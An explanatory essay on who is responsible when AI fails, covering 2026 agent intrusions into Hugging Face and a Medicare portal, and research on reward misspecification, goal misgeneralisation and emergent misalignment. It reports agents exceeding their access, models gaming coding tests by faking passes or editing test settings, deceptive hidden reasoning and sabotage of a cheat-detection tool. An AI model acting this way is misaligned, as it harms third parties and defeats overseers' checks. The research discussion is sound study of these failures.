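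They doubt the catastrophe partly because, like Grace, they expect people to notice small failures first. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it make important decisions. They also regard deception by models as an engineering problem, which developers must look for during development and in use. Critics at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, dispute much of this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argue that controlling AI systems is not enough unless the systems are also aligned, and that people cannot safely give speculative risks a low priority.

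The incidents of 2026 only partly support the robot example. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The failure came to light during a trial, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but their argument depends on failed trials being harmless, and this one reached another company's systems. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026), Joshua Saxe, who formerly worked on AI cybersecurity at Meta, says that this kind of testing had been normal for years, but that models had become powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems.

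In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson had argued that AI's risks justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from releasing dangerous products. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that controls on nuclear weapons work, at great cost, because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The techniques for building AI, however, are widely known, and they think a determined state can match the best models within months.

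They would rather spend the effort on resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They point out that automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and that free access to these tools mostly helped defenders. In Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work*, the former OpenAI employee Joshua Achiam similarly argues that people who worry about AI cyberweapons are missing the point, because the problem is how much insecure software the world runs on.

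The case for resilience is strong because it works whatever the cause. A well-secured server keeps an agent out whether a spy sent it or it was looking for the answer to a test. Another of their objections, that restricting AI companies puts the burden on toolmakers when malicious users do the harm, depends much more on the comparison with tools. It is fair for GTG-1002, but weaker when a developer's own agent breaks into someone's system during a test, because there is no malicious user and restrictions on the developer fall on the party running the agent. The comparison with flaw-finding tools is also weaker in such cases, because those tools report a weakness to the user and stop, whereas the OpenAI agents used the weaknesses they found.

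### The dispute over the word "rogue"

A Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *OpenAI models 'go rogue'* (2026), opened by saying that an OpenAI agent "went rogue" and triggered the hack of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) instead called the models' actions "misaligned" with the goals of their tasks.

In *Humans must always be responsible for AI* (2026), an Irish Times columnist objected to the word "rogue", while admitting to having used it as shorthand. The column was a response to another intrusion, in which an OpenAI agent collecting public figures on medicine spending broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal. The columnist compared blaming the AI to blaming a bullet for a shooting, or to Basil Fawlty, the hotelier in a 1970s British comedy, thrashing his car with a branch because it has broken down. In the columnist's view, OpenAI's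 staff are at fault because they chose the task and designed the limits.

The columnist's explanation of the agent's behaviour fits the comparison with a bullet less well. The columnist says that AI systems exist to achieve objectives, so nobody should have been surprised that the agent, after its requests were blocked, tried one approach after another until it got in. Deven Desai, who studies technology law at the Georgia Institute of Technology, describes the same behaviour in *The ‘War Games’ problem* (2026), named after a 1983 film in which a teenager asks a military computer to play a game of nuclear war and it nearly starts a real one. He says that software given a goal without stated limits will predictably try every route, and that computer scientists have long known this.

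This is the mechanism behind the view that AI risk is a property of the systems themselves, as in Omohundro's chess robot. But the columnist concludes from it that developers are to blame for not setting the limits correctly.

That would follow if developers could set correct limits, but, as with the sales report, they may be unable to write a complete list of prohibitions. Even so, a developer who can predict that an agent will look for another route, though not which one, is responsible for deciding whether and where to run it. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, makes the related argument that developers should not escape responsibility because the exact path to a harm was new or obscure. Desai's claim makes the companies' position harder to defend on this point, because the more predictable the behaviour is, the less they can excuse it as unintended.

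Experts who disagree about whether an AI has "gone rogue" can still agree that its developer bears some responsibility. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent in the Hugging Face attack had not gone rogue, because it did what it was asked and found a way to cheat. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was accurate if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, without implying that the model had developed malicious goals. He added that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to complete the task. Woodward called OpenAI "probably slightly reckless", and Hobbhahn said that whoever builds an AI has to be able to contain it.

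An older use of "rogue" does not favour either explanation. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, applies the word both to systems that malicious people build on purpose and to systems that well-meaning people design without realising the danger. The word is harmless as a description of what an agent did, but it misleads when readers take it as an explanation or as an excuse for the company.

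### How far the comparison goes

A weapon does not choose its target, so the comparison holds for GTG-1002, where people chose the targets. It fits the Medicare portal case less well, because nobody at OpenAI told an agent to break in. A person who lays a landmine also doesn't know who will step on it and is still to blame for the injury, but a landmine, unlike an agent, stays where someone put it.

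Unlike a weapon, an AI agent can also change its method when it meets a barrier, as the Medicare agent did. A homing missile can correct its course, but it can't switch to a different method, such as looking for a password. Even in GTG-1002, where human operators supplied the purpose and the approval, Claude worked out much of the method by searching for weaknesses and determining which stolen passwords opened which systems.

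Training is another difference between a model and a gun. It makes a model's faults harder to trace, but it can also make the model more likely to refuse harmful requests. GTG-1002's operators had to get around Claude's training before it would help them, whereas a rifle can't refuse to fire. That training failed to stop the attack, so the case is poor evidence that model-level safety is enough, but it does show that the model is one place where developers can put a safeguard.

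The Irish Times columnist partly abandons the comparison with a bullet before the end. He or she writes that if an employee had done what the agent did, the only question would be how to divide the blame between the employee and their superiors, which nobody would ask about a bullet and a gunman. The column ends by asking who sent the agent, why they didn't restrain it and why they didn't step in sooner. These are good questions, but they suit the owner of a dangerous dog better than a gunman.

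The comparison still holds in some respects, including access. Deciding who may use a powerful model, and cutting off those who abuse it, can hinder spies much as licensing can hinder armed robbers, although Kapoor and Narayanan would add that freely downloadable models soon catch up. Controls on customers would not have stopped the Medicare intrusion, because the company that built the agent was also its user.

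The comparison is also right about intent. GTG-1002 attacked those organisations because its operators wanted to spy, and the explanation doesn't require Claude to have wanted anything similar. A bullet can cause harm without malice, so when an AI agent causes harm that no person wanted, we needn't assume the agent was malicious.

The comparison also holds for liability, in the limited sense that a company can't pass its responsibility to a thing it made or used. Bernard Montel, a Tenable executive, told TechRadar that this responsibility should be divided. The developer would be responsible for the model's basic safety and its ability to follow instructions, and the business using the model would be responsible for the access it grants. In the Medicare case, OpenAI was both the developer and the business using the model.

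In *Fragments*, Martin Fowler (2026), a software developer and author, suggests that a better comparison for agents that break out of tests is a virus escaping from a laboratory. He holds the model builders morally responsible for failing to put sufficient controls in place. Nobody aims an escaped virus, and it spreads by whatever route is open, so the remedy is to contain it. Unlike a virus, though, OpenAI's Medicare agent broke into the portal while doing a job the company had given it.

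## Three training failures, from a coding bug to a wrongly learned goal

The comparison with weapons doesn't help much when the problem starts in training, because guns aren't trained. Three training failures have become standard examples: a language model that wrote nothing but obscene text, a boat that never finished its race, and a game character that ran past the coin its designers wanted it to collect. Anyone who checked the right lines of code could have found the mistake behind the obscene text, but people still disagree about whether the coin case involved a mistake at all.

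### A reversed sign

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes how a team at OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive tone. No simple formula measures tone, so the team paid people to read four continuations at a time and choose the best. It used these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which text people would prefer. The team then used the reward model's score as the reward for training GPT-2.

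A model that pursued this score alone would have drifted into nonsense that happened to score well. The team therefore subtracted a penalty for departing from the original model, which wrote fairly natural English:

R = r − β × log(π / ρ)

Here R is the final reward and r is the reward model's score. π is the probability of a piece of text under the model being trained, and ρ is its probability under the original model. The penalty is large when the model being trained is likely to write text that the original would almost never write, and β sets the penalty's weight.

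While reorganising the code, someone accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever people liked least. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, because reversing the whole of R turns the penalty for straying from natural English into a bonus. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. From the brief published account, it seems that the two reversals of the penalty cancelled out, so training still favoured fluent text. Some invented numbers show the effect. In each of the last three columns, the model would learn to write the text with the highest number.

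| Continuation | Score (r) | Penalty | Correct code | Whole reward reversed | Penalty reversed again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful and fluent | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Obscene and fluent | −3 | 2 | −5 | 5 | 1 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 10 | −11 | 11 | −9 |

The team had told its raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. Because the sign was reversed, such text received the highest reward, and the model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested letting any rater halt a training run, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop the assembly line.

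This was a bug in the strict sense, and correcting the sign would have removed the problem, so the design-error view explains the cause well. Optimisation explains why the result was so bad. A reversed sign in a company's accounts gives a wrong total, but here training pushed the model towards the text that scored highest under the reversed reward. Two sensible precautions made the outcome worse. The raters' instructions had singled out the most objectionable text, and the penalty kept that text readable.

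The same project also produced a failure that was not caused by a bug. The team trained models to summarise news articles and online posts, using 60,000 human choices. The models learned to copy whole sentences, and did so 98% of the time for news articles and 71% for online posts. Raters still preferred these summaries to ones written by people in 84% of comparisons for news and 96% for posts. The team had told raters to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but had not mentioned copying. It suspected that some raters checked for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate.

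The training did make the summaries more accurate. Of the 30 summaries of each kind that the researchers checked, they judged 29 of the news summaries and 26 of the post summaries accurate, compared with 6 of each from the model before this training. But the team had wanted models that could summarise, and its reward had favoured models that selected sentences. The code had no errors, and if there was a mistake, it was in what the raters had and hadn't been told.

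### A boat that never finished its race

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the best-known misspecified objective in an OpenAI blog post, *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players understand that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course.

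The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

The game counted the points correctly, and training raised the score as intended. The mistake was OpenAI's assumption that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. OpenAI had put the game in an internal benchmark for racing on that basis. The assumption is understandable because it works for people, who mostly start a racing game already wanting to race.

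DeepMind (2020) classes the targets as a *shaping reward*, a reward for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that they are based on changes in some measure of progress. Suppose the boat gained a point for every metre it moved towards the finish along the course and lost a point for every metre it moved back. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, a full circle would add nothing to its score. A designer who knew this could have avoided the problem, so the boat race supports the design-error view more than its fame as a warning about AI might suggest.

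Clark and Amodei, like Russell, thought it was often difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what people want. They suggested letting the agent imitate human players, having people rate its attempts, or training it on many similar games so that it could infer the usual goal. They also expected these remedies to have faults. For example, an agent trained on many games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might learn to treat leaving the road as never serious.

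There is a mathematical reason to doubt that better rewards could solve the problem completely. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* considers a stand-in reward that is optimised in place of the true one, and calls the pair unhackable if raising the stand-in can never lower the true reward. If the agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, this holds only in trivial cases, such as when one of the rewards is constant and so gives no guidance, or when the two rank all behaviour identically. With any other stand-in, some change in behaviour raises the stand-in reward but lowers the true one. The theorem does not show that training will find that change or that the loss will be large, and useful exceptions exist when the agent has only a limited set of behaviours to choose from.

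Learning the reward from people, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, does not fully solve the problem. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) points out that a reward model only approximates what the developer wants, so some misspecification remains. The copied summaries are a mild example of this.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses, lists "AI" as the main cause of the boat race failure and describes the outcome as unintentional. OpenAI's title attributes the failure to the reward function, which people chose. The database entry also places the failure after deployment, although the boat existed only in a research experiment, so its labels are weak evidence. The disagreement is still understandable, because nobody at OpenAI thought of the lagoon, but the agent would not have gone there if people had chosen a reward for racing.

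### A coin that was always in the same place

The coin example of goal misgeneralisation comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles on the way to the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The agent earned points only by touching the coin, which gave 10 points and ended the level. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

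When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran to the old spot, still dodging the obstacles skilfully. The reward was correct, but in the training levels it could not favour "reach the coin" over "run to the end". The researchers' reward, R, gave 10 points for touching the coin. Suppose another reward, R′, gave 10 points for reaching the right-hand end. In the training levels, the character did both at the same moment, so R and R′ would have given the same number in every attempt. The training algorithm uses those numbers to adjust the weights, so with R′ it would have made the same adjustments and produced exactly the same agent.

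The agent learned the easier of the two, and running right doesn't require it to recognise a coin. Langosco and colleagues tested this by looking separately at the agent's two parts. The actor chooses the moves, while the critic predicts how much reward is coming and helps to train the actor. The critic's prediction was high near the end wall and hardly changed when the researchers added or removed a coin. When they made the end wall passable, the agent went through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, continuing past the place where the critic's prediction was highest. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to predict high reward near the wall, so the two parts of the same agent had learned different substitutes for the coin.

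An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so the success rate can be misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude program that only moved right, sometimes jumping or ducking, got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better because it was better at staying alive. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it.

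This failure also differs from the boat's in how the agent scores. An agent with a misspecified reward, like the boat, scores well while doing something unwanted. An agent that has learned the wrong goal scores very well during training, but badly on the same reward once conditions change.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it, and more variation helped further. The difference in reward must have been small. For a rough estimate, suppose agents never die, and an agent that simply runs right hits a misplaced coin 55% of the time. It then averages 10 × (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.55) = 9.91 points per level, compared with 10 for an agent that seeks the coin. That gap of less than 1% was enough to change what the agent learned, whereas without any gap, more training on the same levels could not have helped.

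### Whether a gap in the training data is a mistake

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) argues from cases like this that a correct specification does not guarantee a correct goal. Developers select a model by its outputs on the training examples. Two models can do equally well on all the examples and behave differently elsewhere, so even a perfectly accurate score cannot distinguish them. Which one emerges depends on what is easy to learn with the training method and on chance, such as the random initial weights.

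*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) later formalised this. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if the same behaviour is optimal for both throughout training, and the paper proves that an agent trained in such an environment may end up pursuing the wrong one. Neither argument shows how likely that is.

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind also explain why this can be worse than ordinary failure. In one example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it often had a partner that knew the order. When the researchers gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a bad order, it kept following the partner even though it could see its own reward. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random, and also worse than an agent that had stopped working would have.

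The design-error reply is that the researchers should have moved the coin during training. It is a good reply, because they chose the levels as well as the reward. An engineer who tested a car's brakes only on dry roads couldn't excuse the omission by saying that the test was accurate. The remedy was also simple. Besides the 2% result, Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level would go for it anywhere in the level. On this account, the specification includes the training data, and CoinRun's specification was incomplete. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses "specified" more narrowly and calls the CoinRun goal correctly specified because the agent earned its reward only for the coin. This difference in definition can't settle whether anyone was careless.

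A better test is whether designers could list in advance every feature that needs varying, and CoinRun's history is discouraging. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents cope with levels they haven't seen. The game's designers were specialists thinking about variation, and they generated a practically unlimited supply of levels that varied widely in difficulty, but they put the coin at the far right of every one.

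Real data have the same gaps. Shah and colleagues describe a program for spotting skin cancer that was more likely to call a mark malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Another program predicted pneumonia more often in X-rays from hospitals whose patients were sicker. Someone could have removed the rulers, but only after noticing that they affected the program's predictions.

Some features of the training data stay constant only because the world has not yet changed. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant trained before the Covid-19 pandemic to arrange a woman's social life. She always meets friends in restaurants, so pursuing "book a restaurant" earns the same approval as pursuing "arrange what she prefers" until the pandemic comes and she wants video calls. To prepare for this, its designers would have had to anticipate a pandemic, a major war, a water shortage and any other change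 in conditions that had held constant while they collected their data.

Designers need not try every combination of features. CoinRun suggests that a little variation in the right feature can help a lot, but sometimes much more is needed. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they spread the cheese over a larger and larger area around the corner, the agents kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

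In another of their mazes, the designers' intention was itself incomplete. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Excluding cases where the line was in the way, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was wrong depends on whether the agent was meant to seek yellow objects or lines, and a designer who had never imagined a red line would not have decided which.

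Computers can do part of the searching. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trains an agent alongside a program that keeps choosing levels where the agent's regret is high. Regret is the difference between the best reward available and the reward the agent gets. An agent that runs to the right has no regret when the coin is at the end of the level and a lot when the coin is somewhere else, so the program tends to supply levels with the coin somewhere else, even though nobody asked for them. This reduced goal misgeneralisation. But such a program can change only what the level generator allows, and Shah and colleagues had to modify CoinRun before the coin could be anywhere but the end.

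Armstrong and colleagues tried asking a person instead. Their method used unfamiliar levels, without any reward, to produce two guesses at the goal. A person then chose between two pictures, one illustrating each guess. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The company where some of the researchers worked owns the method and keeps its details secret, so outsiders can't easily check how well it would work elsewhere. The idea is still attractive, because people find it easier to answer a question about the goal than to think of the question themselves.

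A gap in the training data is fairly called a mistake if a competent person at the time could have known to fill it. By that standard, the fixed coin was a minor oversight in 2018 and would be a plain error in a similar product today, while leaving out the pandemic would not be an error. Calling every gap a design mistake, including those nobody could have foreseen, would make the design-error view true by definition and leave engineers nothing to correct. Since careful people will always leave some gaps, goal misgeneralisation supports the claim that care and current methods are not enough.

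This evidence gives much less support to the claim that goal pursuit itself is the hazard. The CoinRun agent did not gather resources or protect itself to further its goal in ways its designers hadn't rewarded. It learned the wrong lesson from limited examples, as did the skin-cancer program, which pursues no goal. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so they are weak evidence of how often it happens in practice.

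### The same failures in language models

With language models, it can be hard to tell a misspecified reward from a wrongly learned goal. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop although its developers had trained it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It may have learned the wrong goal because its training questions were mostly innocent, and on those "give an informative answer" earned as much reward as the intended goal. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first. If they preferred informative answers even when the question was harmful, the model learned what they rewarded, and the fault was in the reward. Shah and colleagues left the matter open after one of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had been inconsistent.

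Recent experiments remove this doubt by controlling the reward. The closest counterpart to CoinRun is *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, by Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026). They turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions, always with option A as the correct answer, and trained ten fairly small language models on them. Every reward was accurate, but a model got the same reward for always choosing A as for solving the problems. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the answer options shuffled.

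Many of the models had learned to choose A. Llama 3.1-8B, a model from Meta, got 82% right after training on shuffled answers. After training with A always correct, it chose A 94% of the time and got only 31% right, compared with 25% for guessing. Some models could still do the maths. In 66% of one model's test answers, an AI judge found that the written working supported the correct answer but the model selected a wrong one. A simpler check, which compared only the last number in the working with the answer, gave a figure of 19%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the pattern resembles CoinRun, where the agent kept its skill and used it for something else.

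The models sometimes showed the same habit on questions unrelated to maths. The researchers asked the most susceptible model 50 times to choose between a harmful act and honest work. It chose the harmful act 84% of the time when that was option A and never when it was option B, because it preferred the letter A rather than harm. A further 200 training steps with shuffled answers removed the habit in some models but not others.

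No competent team would put every correct answer under A by accident. Alibaba's larger Qwen models also avoided the shortcut in the experiment and stayed accurate, but Mishra and colleagues found that size alone did not predict which models would avoid it. A subtler pattern in real training data would be harder to spot, and a team that tested its model on data with the same pattern would see only a high score.

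Developers therefore need tests that show which goal a language model has learned, as moving the coin did for the game agent. Researchers at OpenAI describe one on the company's alignment blog. They first make a model believe that its grader rewards something specific, such as a particular way of writing loops in code. If the model starts writing loops that way, it may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that the user would like them too. To tell which, the researchers make the grader's supposed preferences conflict with those of the user or OpenAI's leadership, and see which the model follows. As with the coin, researchers have to think of the rival explanation before they can test for it.

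Even plain errors in the reward can be harder to notice than the reversed sign was. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) examines a 2025 result in which random or incorrect rewards raised the maths scores of one family of models. It finds that this can happen when training covers a narrow range of questions that the model already tends to answer correctly, but that random rewards make the model worse when the range is broad. A team that scrambled its reward by accident could therefore see scores rise for a while and conclude that training was working properly.

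An unintended reward in training led the public version of ChatGPT to mention goblins unusually often. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced them to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, where a signal meant to reward good answers also favoured metaphors about mythical creatures. That personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to the other personalities. Cheating learned in training can also spread, with more serious results.

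This was a misspecified reward, and OpenAI corrected it once it knew. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says that the company retired the personality in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But the company had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and employees testing the new model in Codex, its coding tool, immediately noticed the goblins.

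## Cheating learned in training that spread to other misconduct

ChatGPT's goblin habit spread from one personality to the others without changing. Training a model to do one bad thing can lead it to do different bad things in unrelated situations, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. The example closest to a company's everyday practice comes from Anthropic and began with coding tasks that a model could pass by cheating.

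### Anthropic's exploitable tasks

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on programming tasks from Anthropic's training of Claude. They chose tasks they knew had loopholes and taught the model about the loopholes, either by adding documents about them to its earlier training data or by describing them in its instructions.

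A program grades such coding tasks by running tests on the model's code. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) copied the design, including its three ways to cheat, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The model's code could exit with a success signal before any test ran. It could return an object that registered as equal to whatever the test compared it with. It could also change a settings file so that the tests reported a pass. Each cheat earned the reward for passing, so training reinforced it.

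MacDiarmid and colleagues also tested the model on matters unrelated to these tasks. Other misconduct rose sharply when the model learned to cheat, although training had never rewarded this other misconduct. When they asked the model about its goals, in about half of its answers it described a harmful aim in its private reasoning and then gave a reassuring reply. In another test, the model worked as a coding agent on a tool for detecting cheating by AI models, and it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of attempts.

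Anthropic then tried the usual fix, further training on chat-like prompts that rewarded helpful and harmless answers. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), this removed the misconduct from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent. A company that checked only conversations would have concluded that the misconduct was gone.

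### Permission to cheat

A different remedy, called *inoculation prompting*, worked much better. In some training runs, the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still learned to cheat, but Dubiński and colleagues report that the wider misconduct fell by 75–90%. The researchers left the permission out of the later tests, so the difference had to come from what the model had learned.

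MacDiarmid and colleagues explain the result by what models learn from human writing, in which people who cheat often lie and betray others too. Training that rewards forbidden cheating makes the model more like a person who cheats, and so more likely to lie and betray as well. If the cheating is permitted, learning to do it doesn't bring those other traits, much as bluffing at poker doesn't make someone a liar at work.

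In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this explanation on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so an honest solution would fail. Misalignment rose as the model began to cheat. It didn't rise when they closed the loopholes, and models that had permission to cheat had about the same misalignment scores as models that never learned to cheat.

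The researchers then tried to change which traits the model picked up along with cheating. They trained it on about 19,000 invented documents that described cheats as people who judge actions by their consequences, and let it learn to cheat as before. Afterwards it was much more likely to reason about moral questions in terms of consequences. Neither the documents alone nor the cheating alone had much effect. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the researchers chose the association in advance and it appeared.

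Breaking an existing association was harder. Another set of about 56,000 documents presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model's answers supported this view, including in debate, but after learning to cheat it was more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. Its scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A model's stated view of cheating is therefore a poor predictor of how learning to cheat will affect it. The experiment used only one model and few documents compared with pre-training, and *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports more success with a related method. That method reduced misalignment outside the training subject from 0.41 to 0.17, although the bad behaviour in training was risky advice rather than cheating.

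The system-property view does not easily explain why giving the model permission to cheat reduced its other misconduct. With or without permission, the model pursued the same reward on the same tasks and learned to cheat. If pursuing a goal were enough to make a model commit sabotage, permission should have made little difference. Optimisation explains why the model found the loopholes, but what it had read about cheats seems to explain much of its later misconduct. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives optimisation a larger role. It suggests that a model may progress from one shortcut to a general strategy of pursuing whatever it can get its evaluator to reward. That could explain cheating on new tasks, but it is a less natural explanation for sabotage that earns no reward.

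The design-error view better explains the cause, because the loopholes were a human mistake, or in this case a deliberate imitation of one, and closing them prevented the spread. It is weaker as an account of what a careful person could have foreseen. Someone who leaves a loophole in a coding test expects bad code, but has no particular reason to expect sabotage of safety research. The obvious precaution, telling models not to cheat, also failed at the UK institute, where they learned to cheat anyway. Few engineers would have thought of permitting the cheating instead, though Anthropic has now begun using that technique in training Claude.

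### Insecure code, and the same code for a class

The contrast between forbidden and permitted behaviour had appeared in an earlier study that did not involve cheating. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025; revised version in *Nature*, 2026), Betley and colleagues took finished models and trained them further, a process called fine-tuning. In each training example, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw.

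The models then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. They praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a programming model. About 20% of GPT-4o's answers to eight open-ended questions were misaligned.

Two comparison groups of models helped identify the cause. One was trained on secure code written in response to the same requests. The other was trained on the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither group became broadly misaligned, so the flaws in the code alone couldn't explain the hostility. Betley and colleagues suggested that a helpful assistant might write flawed code for a teacher, but that secretly giving it to a user implies bad intentions.

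The 20% figure needs some caution. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions after seeing which answers were interesting. On 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

The teaching version was also less harmless than it first looked. Dubiński and colleagues, who include some of the original researchers, trained the newer GPT-4.1 on it and then asked the eight questions in a form that resembled a teacher's request. On average, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, although the same models answered almost perfectly when asked in the ordinary way. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%.

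### Misconduct that waits for a cue

Other remedies also leave models that behave well until something in the question resembles their training. Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment*. The figures below are all for the same eight questions, with and without such a cue.

| Training | Model | No cue | With a cue | The cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | GPT-4o | 20% | 65% | A coding context |
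| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 25.0% | A request to answer as a Python string |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% | A request to answer as a Python string |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% | A request that sounds like a teacher's |

Adding a little ordinary chat to the data almost eliminated the problem on the standard test, but much of it remained outside that test. Training on ordinary chat afterwards nearly eliminated the problem altogether, leaving 0.41%.

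The cue can also be unrelated to computers. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was harmless recipes for other dishes. GPT-4o gave a misaligned answer 8.7% of the time when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

A training mistake can therefore outlast the data that caused it. When a programmer fixes a bug in ordinary software, the bug is gone the next time the program runs. When a developer closes loopholes in a set of training tasks, the model that learned from them is still changed, and the developer must either retrain it from an earlier version or try to repair it. Checking whether a repair worked may require knowing what was wrong with the data, because a tester without that knowledge would have no reason to ask the model about fishing trips.

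Giving a model permission to misbehave during training can also leave some misconduct hidden. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under an instruction to be malicious, it behaved much better without the instruction. But a harmless instruction, such as one to seek the truth, could bring the misconduct back. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) mentions that, in work on other kinds of bad behaviour, the technique made two of six models more willing to misbehave when a user asked them to.

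Anthropic's version may be more robust than these. Its model learned from its own attempts and wrote out its reasoning, while the GPT-4.1 experiment used ready-made answers without reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested both features in a simpler experiment. They trained models to give wrong answers to trivia questions, then repeated the training instruction as a cue. Learning from its own answers cut GPT-4.1's misalignment from 21.6% to 11.6%. With reasoning included, misalignment in the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 was 3.1%, compared with 18.4% in an earlier run without reasoning. They did not test reinforcement learning, so it is uncertain how much misalignment remains hidden in a model trained Anthropic's way.

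### Attempts to repeat the results

Researchers outside Anthropic have reproduced the cheating more easily than the misconduct that followed it. Golechha and colleagues trained four openly available models, two from the Olmo family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. All four learned to cheat when the instructions described the loopholes, but the wider misconduct appeared inconsistently. In the worst of these runs, the misconduct rate averaged 6.4% across six tests. The average reached 12.8% in a run where an Olmo model had learned about the cheats from documents.

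Most of that average came from a single test, in which the model plays a trading assistant and learns that its employer will expand the AI programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. In the 12.8% run, the model tried to frame a colleague 65% of the time, but it scored only 2.5–5.5% on the other tests for which Golechha and colleagues list results. They wrote a stricter marking scheme because the original had counted gibberish and confused answers from smaller models as misaligned. The effect of permission was unclear, unlike in Jose and Stastny's work with Llama. Some of the most extreme behaviour came from runs that combined documents and hints because of a misconfiguration.

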